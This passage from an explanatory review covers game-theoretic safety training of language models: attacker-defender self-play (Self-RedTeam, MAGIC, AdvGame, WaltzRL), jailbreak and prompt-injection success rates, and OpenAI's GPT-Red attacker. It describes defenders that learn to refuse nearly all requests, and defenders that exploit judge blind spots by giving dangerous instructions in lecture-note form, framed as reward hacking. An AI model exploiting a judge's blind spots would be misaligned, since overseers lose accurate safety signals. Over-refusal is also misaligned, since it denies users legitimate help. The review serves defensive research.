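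If the regulator cannot commit to an audit rate, some developers cheat at equilibrium. Suppose an audit costs the regulator $0.5 million and catching a violation is worth $5 million to it. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 20% of developers skip the safeguard (20% × 0.5 × $5 million = $0.5 million). Developers are indifferent between complying and cheating when the regulator audits 40% of the time. At equilibrium, the regulator spends about as much on audits as it would with a commitment, but one in five developers still breaks the rule. Doubling the fine would cut the audit rate to 20%, but one in five developers would still skip the safeguard, because that share depends only on the regulator's costs and gains.

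Commitment works by binding the regulator to something it would rather not do at the time. An and colleagues give an example in which action *a* always gives the leader a higher payoff than action *b*, whatever the follower does. If both players choose at once, the leader plays *a* and gets 3. If the leader instead commits to playing *b* half the time, the follower switches to a reply that is better for the leader, who then gets 4.5 on average. A regulator could commit through a law or a multi-year budget that fixes the number of audits. Publishing how many audits took place would let developers check that it is keeping the commitment.

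### Regulating privacy and fairness together

Real regulators usually have to set the standard as well as the fine, and more than one may supervise the same model. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulate a game between a company that wants an accurate model, a privacy regulator and a fairness regulator. The privacy regulator limits the privacy budget, a measure from differential privacy of how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The fairness regulator limits how much the model's predictions may differ between groups. Each regulator fines the company in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit, and the company minimises the sum of its error rate and the fines, converted to the same scale.

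When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the company exceeded at least one of the limits in all four simulated settings. Fines that were too low had a similar effect, because the company could treat them as a cost of doing business.

Whichever side moved first did better. In a task of guessing gender from photographs of faces, when the company chose its model first, the model was 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries. The gap between groups grew by only 0.02, but the privacy budget was 4 higher, which is a large loss of protection. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should announce their requirements before companies build their models. The order of moves matters here, unlike in a zero-sum game, because accuracy, privacy and fairness only partly conflict.

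The regulators do not know how much a fine matters to the company, so they have to find the right level by trial and error. In one simulation, they started with a penalty scale of 1 for both the privacy and fairness rules, and the company often broke the fairness limit. Raising both scales to 3 ended the fairness violations but left a privacy violation, which disappeared at a privacy scale of 4.5. In another test, however, very large privacy penalties led to weaker privacy, with privacy budgets 0.25 higher on average.

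These results depend on regulators' ability to measure violations. Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a privacy guarantee from a finished model is nearly impossible with a realistic number of samples. Their regulators instead train similar models on their own data to estimate what privacy budget the task requires. This may not expose a company that lies about how it trained its model. If audits missed half of the violations, fines would have to double to have the same average effect. The trade-offs also differ between tasks, so penalties that work for guessing gender may be too weak or too strict for guessing age.

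### When developers and regulators copy each other

So far, the players have worked out their best strategies. Evolutionary game theory assumes instead that they copy whoever is doing well, which may be closer to how firms in a new industry behave. In the inspection example, let x be the share of developers who skip the safeguard and q the share of regulators who audit, with many regulators in different countries. Skipping pays $2 million minus 5q million more than complying, and auditing pays 2.5x million minus $0.5 million more than not auditing. In the standard model of imitation, the replicator equation, each share grows in proportion to its advantage:

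dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2.5x − 0.5)

Suppose 5% of developers skip the safeguard and 60% of regulators audit. At that audit rate, skipping isn't worth the risk, so fewer developers do it. But with so few offenders to catch, auditing isn't worth the effort, so fewer regulators audit. Once fewer than 40% of regulators audit, more developers skip, and once more than 20% of developers skip, more regulators audit. The two shares circle around the equilibrium without reaching it, so a year with few violations may only be a low point before the next rise.

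Users are a third population in such models. If they cannot tell which developers comply, they can only trust all of them or avoid all of them, and avoiding all of them punishes honest and dishonest developers equally. If regulators publish violations and the offender loses another $10 million because users leave, the effect is the same as doubling the fine. The cycle then centres on a 20% audit rate, but the share of developers who skip the safeguard still averages 20%. To lower that share, users have to change what regulators gain from catching violations. If public approval raised that gain from $5 million to $10 million per violation, the average share would fall to 10%.

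## Setting the rewards when both players are language models

A developer who trains two language models against each other can't list every possible prompt and answer, but can shape the game by setting the rewards, which are the scores each model learns to raise. Badly chosen rewards can produce a defender that gets a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

### A theorem about safe answers

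Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a training method called Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and prove a theorem about the game it uses. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. A harmful answer scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more, depending on how helpful it is. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, which makes the game zero-sum.

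Write V(a, d) for the average score when the attacker plays a and the defender plays d, and let (a\*, d\*) be a Nash equilibrium. According to the theorem, the defender then answers every possible prompt safely. The proof has two steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0 whatever the attacker did. It gains nothing by switching to that strategy, so V(a\*, d\*) ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could send the same prompt y every time. It gains nothing by switching to that either, so V(y, d\*) ≥ V(a\*, d\*) for every prompt y.

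Together, these give V(y, d\*) ≥ 0 for every y. If some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would switch to it, and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- **An exact equilibrium.** Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem doesn't promise that training will reach one. After Self-RedTeam training, the model Qwen2.5 7B still gave harmful answers to 49% of the jailbreaks in one test set.
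- **A correct judge.** "Safe" means whatever the judge scores at 0 or above.
- **A free choice of prompts.** Step 2 needs an attacker who can switch to any prompt. In training, the attacker rewrites requests from a fixed list and loses reward if its version turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues treat the extra training rules as limits on the strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem still holds within those limits. The guarantee then covers only attackers who respect the limits. One limit on the defender forbids refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy used in step 1 of the proof. The proof therefore needs the added assumption that some permitted strategy answers all harmless requests and is still safe on every prompt.

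### Safe on average

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers, and V(y, d\*) is an average over them. Suppose a helpful answer to some prompt scores 0.5. If the defender gives that answer 90% of the time and a harmful one otherwise, the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35

The average score is above 0, so it satisfies the inequality. Yet somebody who sends the prompt five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With these scores, up to a third of the answers to a prompt could be harmful without the average falling below 0.

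An equilibrium can include such a careless defender, who would score 0.5 by always giving the helpful answer, because a Nash equilibrium requires good play only against the prompts that the attacker actually sends. If the attacker sends only requests that the defender refuses, the score is 0. The attacker then has no reason to switch to a prompt that averages 0.35, and the defender loses nothing by handling that prompt badly. A real attacker who needs only one harmful answer would switch to that prompt, so the payoffs don't match that attacker's goals.

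*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender plays a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The paper assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other fallback answer that scores at least 0, and proves that every answer the defender might give in this equilibrium then scores at least 0.

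To see why, let M be the highest score any answer to a given prompt can get. The fallback ensures that M is at least 0. The defender can average M by always giving an answer that scores M, and any chance of a lower-scoring answer would pull the average below M. A defender who plays a best response therefore gives only answers that score M. In the example, M is 0.5, so a strategy that averages 0.35 is not a best response.

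This proof starts from a defender that already answers every prompt as well as possible, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It doesn't use the attacker's strategy. The attacker matters during training, when it looks for prompts that the defender still handles badly.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate one by training the two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. On WildGuardTest, a set of ready-made jailbreaks, this cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker not used in the training, still succeeded on 54.7% of harmful requests, down from 75%. At the equilibrium in the theorem, both rates would be zero.

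### A defender that refuses everything

Suppose there are only two prompts, a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a cake recipe. Helping with the bomb scores −1 and a good recipe scores 1.

| Defender's strategy | Score on the bomb request | Score on the cake request | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the bomb request, answer the cake request | 0 | 1 | 0 |

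Both defenders score 0 against an attacker who always asks about the bomb, and no defender can score higher against that attacker. Each strategy in the table therefore forms a Nash equilibrium with it, and the equal scores give training no signal that the second strategy is better.

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show that, in the general game, always refusing is an equilibrium strategy if the attacker sends only prompts on which no defender can average a reward above 0. At the other extreme, a defender they call an oracle refuses malicious requests and answers all others as helpfully as possible. They also argue that using one network for both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, weakens the attacker.

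*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the result to attacks spread over several messages. Its basic game scores only malicious conversations, so a defender who always refuses gets the best possible score, 0, against any attacker. To avoid this, the paper proposes maximising helpfulness subject to zero failures.

The stricter equilibrium in *MAGIC* would also exclude the first defender in the table, because that defender gives a poor answer to the cake request. But in practice a model learns only from the prompts it sees, so the developer still has to include harmless requests in training.

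Models sometimes learn to refuse almost every request. Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training, an existing defence that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, to Llama 3.1 8B. The model became very hard to attack, but it answered only 0.4% of the harmless, dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark, down from 92.4%.

### When the judge is wrong

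Since the judge defines what counts as safe, the defender learns the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes do little damage. If the judge misses a random 5% of harmful answers and gives them a reward of 0.5, a harmful answer still averages 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.925, far below the reward of 0 for refusing.

A consistent blind spot in the judge is much worse. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to any dangerous instructions that look like lecture notes. The defender's best response is to supply dangerous instructions in that form. The attacker is rewarded for low scores, so its training gives it no incentive to find prompts that elicit these answers. Training the two models longer would not expose the mistake, and an exact equilibrium would preserve it. Mistakes in the other direction cause over-refusal. If the judge marks ordinary medical advice as harmful, the defender learns to withhold it.

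Test results also depend on the judge. On the adversarial prompts of WildGuardTest, the original Qwen2.5 7B had an attack success rate of 30.3% with WildGuard as the judge in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 36.5% with Qwen3Guard in those by Wen and colleagues, and 38.6% with GPT-4o in Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Other details of the tests also differed, so the judges may not explain the whole spread, but a developer should be wary of comparing attack success rates across papers.

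Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had only learned to score well with its judge, a failure known as reward hacking. When tested with WildGuard, a version trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with WildGuard itself. Self-RedTeam also lowered attack success rates when other judges scored the answers, and improved results on several benchmarks with predefined labels. These results are good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one particular judge, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on errors several judges share, since language models may overlook the same things. To look for such errors, a developer can have people check a random sample of the answers that the judge rated safe.

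### Rewarding answers to harmless prompts

The rewards in Self-RedTeam's training differ from those in the theorem. Half of the training requests are harmless. The judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gets r_h for a safe answer and −r_h for a harmful one. It also gets r_f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and −r_f for the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of the sum of these two rewards. Both players also get small rewards for other things, such as using the right format.

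*MAGIC* uses almost the same rule, with r_h = 1 and r_f = 0.5. The defender's rewards are then:

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Always refusing is no longer an equilibrium strategy. If the defender always refused, the attacker would send only harmless prompts, limiting the defender's reward to 0.5. The defender could then get a higher reward by answering them.

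The theorem still holds, with different numbers, provided r_h is larger than r_f. Refusals then always score above 0 and harmful answers always score below 0. With the values in the table, refusing everything scores at least 0.5 on any prompt, so the defender's answers to each prompt average at least 0.5 at equilibrium. Because this guarantee covers only the average, up to a third of the answers to a harmful prompt could still be harmful. If some defender could handle every prompt correctly, the value of the game would be 1.5. That is the highest score an answer can get, so every answer would have to be right for a prompt to average 1.5, and the guarantee would cover single answers. If r_f were larger than r_h, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score above 0, and the theorem would no longer rule it out.

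The two rewards also determine how cautious the defender is when it can't tell whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose it puts the probability at q, and that answering a harmful prompt would do harm. The average rewards are:

- refusing: 1.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + q
- answering: −1.5q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − 3q

Refusing is better once q is above 25%. In general, the threshold is r_f / (r_h + 2r_f). The theorem requires r_f to be below r_h, which keeps the threshold below one third. This version of the theorem therefore doesn't apply if a developer wants the model to answer prompts that are 40% likely to be harmful.

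The rule reduces over-refusal but does not reliably prevent it. In one variant of Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 53% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. Training with *MAGIC* slightly raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the 7B version of Qwen2.5 answered, from 94.0% to 94.5%, but lowered it for the 14B version, from 93.6% to 88.8%.

### Giving the attacker its own goal

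Paulus and colleagues argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, so it could do well by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, without learning to extract harmful help. Their method, AdvGame, drops the zero-sum rewards and trains two separate models.

The AdvGame judge looks for two qualities. An answer complies if it does what the original request asked, and deflects if it offers safe information on a related subject. When the request is harmful, the defender gets its reward for deflecting and the attacker gets one if the defender complies. When the request is harmless, these rewards swap. Suppose each quality is worth 1 point. For a harmful request, the rewards are then:

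| Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker earns the same reward whether the defender responds with gibberish or harmful help, while the AdvGame attacker is rewarded only for harmful help. For a similar reason, Robey and colleagues gave the attacker an objective separate from the defender's in their work on image classifiers.

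The judge in AdvGame sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually. For the attacker, it compares two prompts together with the answers they produced. When Paulus and colleagues replaced this pairwise judge with one that scored answers separately, the scores during training looked better, although the two judges' scores were not directly comparable. On outside tests with Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. They consider this a sign of reward hacking, but do not claim that pairwise judges are always better.

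The AdvGame experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024 that are far behind today's best. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model under test. PAIR writes readable prompts, while GCG searches for strings that may look like nonsense.

| Test (all figures in %) | Qwen, original | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: HarmBench | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
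| Attack success: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| Attack success: "Do Anything Now" role play | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Attack success: PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| Attack success: GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless requests answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
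| Chat quality: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

Most attacks succeeded much less often, and the models kept their general abilities. Llama's results are less convincing because it remained vulnerable to role play and failed to help with three in ten harmless requests that looked like attacks. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which fits Qwen better than Llama. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both models, but AdvGame does not train against unreadable prompts like GCG's.

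The new rewards account for only part of the improvement over Self-RedTeam, because AdvGame also changed the judge and the training algorithm. One variant kept the new rewards and the two separate models, but used separate scores and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time against Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam, 22.3% with this variant and 8.5% with the full method. On HarmBench, the rates were 16.8%, 14.9% and 4.7%, so most of the gain there came from the changes to the judge and the training algorithm.

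AdvGame gives up the theorem that Liu and colleagues proved. Step 2 relies on an attacker who wants the defender's lowest possible score, and this attacker ignores prompts that merely produce gibberish. The proof in *MAGIC* doesn't need such an attacker, but it fails here for another reason. AdvGame penalises each model for moving away from its starting version, which keeps the text readable and the training stable. If π₀ is the starting model, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the defender's best strategy is

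π\*(answer | prompt) ∝ π₀(answer | prompt) × e^(R/β)

Every answer the starting model could give therefore keeps some probability. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and a safe one otherwise, and the safe answer's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, the defender at equilibrium still gives the harmful answer about once in 200,000 times. Self-RedTeam has a weaker penalty of the same kind, so strictly speaking the theorem does not describe its training either. *MAGIC* sets the penalty to zero.

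Paulus and colleagues show that the penalty also gives the game exactly one equilibrium, as long as each model can freely set the probability of every answer. This rules out what happened in the bomb and cake example, where a useful equilibrium existed alongside one in which the model always refused.

### Replacing the attacker with a partner

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the game cooperative. In its method, WaltzRL, a conversation model drafts an answer and a feedback model checks it. If the feedback model labels the draft harmful or needlessly unhelpful, it suggests changes, and the conversation model revises the answer. The developer deploys both models, so an attacker has to get past both.

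The conversation model gets 1 for an answer that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 for any other. The feedback model's main reward is the conversation model's score after the revision minus its score before. The feedback model therefore earns 1 for turning a bad answer into a good one and loses 1 for the reverse, but only if it also labelled the draft correctly. A separate judge model supplies the correct labels, so cases it consistently misjudges affect the rewards here as well.

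A harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal both score 0, so the conversation model does best to refuse only when a prompt is more than 50% likely to be harmful. This threshold is twice as high as under the rewards in *MAGIC*. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is worse than an unnecessary refusal would need to change the rewards.

On Llama 3.1 8B, WaltzRL lowered the average attack success rate over three test sets from 26.5% to 3.7%. Over-refusal, averaged over two sets of harmless prompts, fell from 25.7% to 7.6%. To see how much the partner contributed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained the conversation model alone with the same reward:

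| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The reward alone produced nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal, while the partner mainly helped against attacks. The filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces any exchange it classifies as unsafe with a refusal, so it stopped many attacks but increased over-refusal. The second model adds some delay, though it intervened in only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

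The equilibrium theorem does not apply to WaltzRL, because the prompts come from fixed collections of attacks and harmless requests, and neither player chooses them. Neither model is rewarded for finding other prompts that the two handle badly. A developer who uses this method needs another way to find those prompts, such as an attacker that keeps learning.

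## Training the attacker and the defender against each other

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date as the defender learns to resist them. Self-play training replaces the list with an attacker that keeps learning, so the defender faces attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. Its success depends on whether the attacker and defender share a model, how the training turns scores into updates, and how many different opponents the attacker trains against.

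### One round of Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, the method with the equilibrium theorem, one language model plays both roles. A training round has five steps:

1. **Seed prompt.** The training program draws a harmful or harmless request from a list of 26,000. A harmful request might ask for software that deletes government files, and a harmless one for software that reads public government files.
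2. **Rewritten attack.** Following the attacker's instructions, the model reasons privately and rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. **Answer.** Following the defender's instructions, the same model reads only the rewritten request, reasons privately and answers.
4. **Scoring.** The judge model, WildGuard, labels the prompt and the answer, and these labels determine most of each player's reward.
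5. **Update.** Training makes attacks and answers more likely if they earned more than average, and less likely if they earned less. Both roles change the same weights.

In step 5, each role has its own average. If a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and the defender wins 80% of rounds, the defender averages 0.6 and the attacker −0.6. A successful defence is then 0.4 above the defender's average, while a successful attack is 1.6 above the attacker's, so training gives the rarer success more weight. With one pooled average of 0, both kinds of success would count equally, and the attacker would learn less from its few successes. Liu and colleagues found that separate averages were critical when one model learns both roles.

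### Safer models and the cost in conversation

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks, made up of 11 fixed test sets and three automated attackers. The table shows percentages before and after training. Chat quality is the share of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons that the model wins against GPT-4o.

| Model | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: HarmBench, disguised | Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak | Chat quality |
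|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

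The paper's summary reports safety improvements of up to 95%. Reductions that large come from undisguised harmful requests, which the models mostly refused already. On one such set, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On four sets of disguised requests, the rates for the four ordinary models fell by 33% to 68%. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several messages, still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7B version of Qwen2.5, down from 88% before training.

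The gains were also smaller when another group measured them. La Malfa and colleagues tested a Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5 7B on WildJailbreak and found that attack success had fallen from 89.7% to 72.6%, a drop of 17 points compared with 37 in the table. Self-play helped in both sets of tests, but its benefit is hard to quantify.

The table also includes a correction for lost conversational ability. Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary fine-tuning into the self-play, using 30,000 answers that the starting model had written itself. Their comparison on Qwen2.5 14B shows what this did:

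| Training | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: "Do Anything Now" | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only, on fixed attacks, with fine-tuning | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play alone | 27.2 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

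Self-play alone produced the safest model but reduced its chat quality by more than 40%. Fine-tuning restored the quality but lowered safety on WildJailbreak by ten points. When both models were fine-tuned, the self-play model was safer on WildJailbreak than the one trained on fixed attacks, but it was not safer against the "Do Anything Now" role play.

Private reasoning may not have helped this model. The version without it resisted both kinds of attack better than the full method and kept almost the same chat quality, though it scored two points lower on answering harmless requests. Private reasoning mattered much more for Llama, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests without it. A developer would therefore have to test each model with and without private reasoning.

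Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, because the model also had to write the attacks. When both methods included fine-tuning, they took about the same time.

### One shared model or two

Sharing one model saves memory, but La Malfa and colleagues argue that it weakens the attacker. Let g_D be the direction in which changing the weights most improves the defender's answers to the current attacks. Let g_A be the direction that most improves the attacks against the current answers. If the roles share weights, a small defender update of size η changes the attacker's average reward by about

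η(g_A · g_D − |g_D|²)

The second term is ordinary competition, which would also occur with two separate models. The attacker earns less because the defender has improved. The first term is a side effect of using one model for both roles, since the same update also changes how the model writes attacks. If g_A and g_D partly oppose each other, g_A · g_D is negative and each improvement in defence also makes the attacks worse. La Malfa and colleagues predict that the model will settle into a compromise, mediocre at both roles.

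*Reflections and Fragments* compared the two update directions in 500 episodes and found a small conflict, with an average cosine of about −0.008, or an angle of 90.5 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, neither update would affect the other role. The difference from zero is statistically clear. A slight conflict might add up over many updates, but this measurement doesn't show that it does.

La Malfa and colleagues' method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, avoids the conflict by freezing the base model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Their largest adapters for the 14B version of Qwen2.5 had 250 million weights, about 2% of the model's total, and training took five hours on three graphics processors. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) also uses separate adapters on a frozen model to train web-browsing agents against adaptive prompt injection.

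To compare attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to disguise. They first tested the attacks on the untrained model and then on the defender that the rival method had produced:

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success against the rival's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |
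| Separate adapters, 7B | 24% | 18% |

The first column of results is the better test of the attackers because they face the same opponent. The second column's results also depend on the defenders, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from stronger attacks.

The stronger attackers did not always produce stronger defenders. The 3B defender with separate adapters beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. At 7B each method won three and they tied on one, and at 14B Self-RedTeam won five. The methods also differ in two ways, since Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for both roles and retrains all of them, while the separate adapters change only a few. Training one shared adapter for both roles would separate the two effects. Some adapter runs failed completely and produced strings of exclamation marks.

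### Comparing attempts within a group

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame, found GRPO unstable for training an attacker and a defender together. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made it work in *Learning to Attack and Defend* with two separate models and three additions.

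For attackers with several rewards, the first addition by Bullwinkel and colleagues puts each reward on a common scale within a group before combining them. One reward measures how harmful the defender's answer is, and another measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and keeps to the original request. If the first ranged from 0 to 1 within a group and the second only from 0.8 to 0.9, the second would hardly affect the ranking if training simply added them.

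They also trained the attacker alone before the defender began training. When both started untrained, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. If every attack in a group fails, all of them score the same and neither model learns from them. They also updated the two models in turn, switching every ten steps.

Leaving out any of the three raised the average attack success rates, but each version was run only three times, so the sizes of the increases are uncertain. On WildJailbreak, the full method had an average attack success rate of 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. Without the attacker's head start, the average was 32.1% and the standard deviation was 16.9 points. The wider spread matters to a developer who can do only one run, because its result could be far from the average.

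Training a model to attack was much more effective than only removing its refusals. An attacker trained from Qwen2.5 14B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with a single message. A version of the same model with its refusals removed, but no training to attack, succeeded on 25.5%.

A stronger attacker also produced a safer defender. Before this training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 85.9% of the time. Training against a 7B attacker lowered this to 31.7%, and a 14B attacker lowered it to 21.2%. But the defender trained against the 14B attacker also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8% instead of 95.6%, so greater caution may explain part of the improvement.

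AdvGame did better on WildJailbreak, with 8.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the original model and their own defender each answered 95.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while AdvGame's defender answered 81.2%. They took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who found almost no change on XSTest when they compared their model before and after training, so the gap may come from differences between the tests.

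Their main unsolved problem was that the attacker came to rely on a narrow set of disguises. They suggest this is why the defender remained weak against unfamiliar attacks such as "Do Anything Now", which still succeeded 24% of the time.

### Why attackers settle on one kind of attack

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to vary its methods. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 35% of the time and all others succeed 21% of the time. Each update multiplies the first kind's share by e^0.35 and the others' share by e^0.21, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. After 24 updates, the first kind has grown from 10% of attacks to 76%, even though the others still succeed 21% of the time.

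A defender that learns should slow this down. As one attack becomes common, the defender sees more of it and learns to resist it, which makes other attacks relatively more successful. Liu and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing Self-RedTeam with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning, and no tactic made up more than 30% of them. The other attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks and kept to the original intent of its assigned requests only about 60% of the time.

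Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, got a less encouraging result with GRPO. The measure was the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, as a share of its value before training:

| Training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed defender | 50% | 52% |
| Learning defender | 89% | 55% |
| Learning defender, attacker learns at half speed | 99% | 71% |

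The learning defender delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it. By the end of that run, more than four fifths of the attacks began with the same four words. Midway through training, attacks with the most common opening had succeeded 35% of the time and the others 21%, which are the rates used in the example above. Slower learning also helped less than it appears to in the table, because the slower attacker had made less progress. When Tava compared the runs at similar success rates, the attacks from the attacker learning at half speed were less diverse than those from the attacker learning at full speed against a learning defender.

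Tava ran each version only once, and the defender learned little. Each defender update took about 12 steps, and 57–65% of attacks in the main run still succeeded at the end. Training therefore put little pressure on the attacker to change its most-used method. In Self-RedTeam the defender did catch up, which may explain why its attacks stayed diverse for longer.

For the defender, a large collection of similar attacks can be poor training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November that training on more prompt injections had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a bigger collection may repeat the same attack many times. Repetition explains why extra examples might add little, but does not by itself explain why they would do harm. An agent may learn to recognise the wording of the repeated attack and treat other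 planted text as safe.

A developer should therefore count the kinds of attack in the training data as well as the examples. If 86.3% of 10,000 attacks use one tactic, only 1,370 use any other. Leaving some kinds of attack out of the training data entirely, then testing the defender on them, would show whether it can handle kinds it wasn't trained on.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's word choice varied, but neither did much to broaden its strategies. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several different defenders. OpenAI took the second approach on a much larger scale.

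### GPT-Red and its rules

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and uses only internally. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it mainly for prompt injection. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

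In the main threat model, the defender is an agent carrying out a user's task, and the attacker can change one tool response or a few unprotected files. The attacker might control the body of an email, part of a web page or a downloaded report, but not the user's request or the agent's standing instructions. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

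The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will replace. It can also try a limited number of drafts on the defender. Sometimes it then sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each word. Few outsiders would know that much, so the game assumes a better-informed attacker than most real ones. But an outsider might be able to plant text in several places, which GPT-Red can't do.

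Programs and judge models check every attack and may reject one that is too long or does not fit the format of the tool response. For jailbreaks, they also reject conversations that no plausible user would have, and requests that already contain the forbidden information and ask only for a translation. Without such rules, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks from which the developer learns nothing useful.

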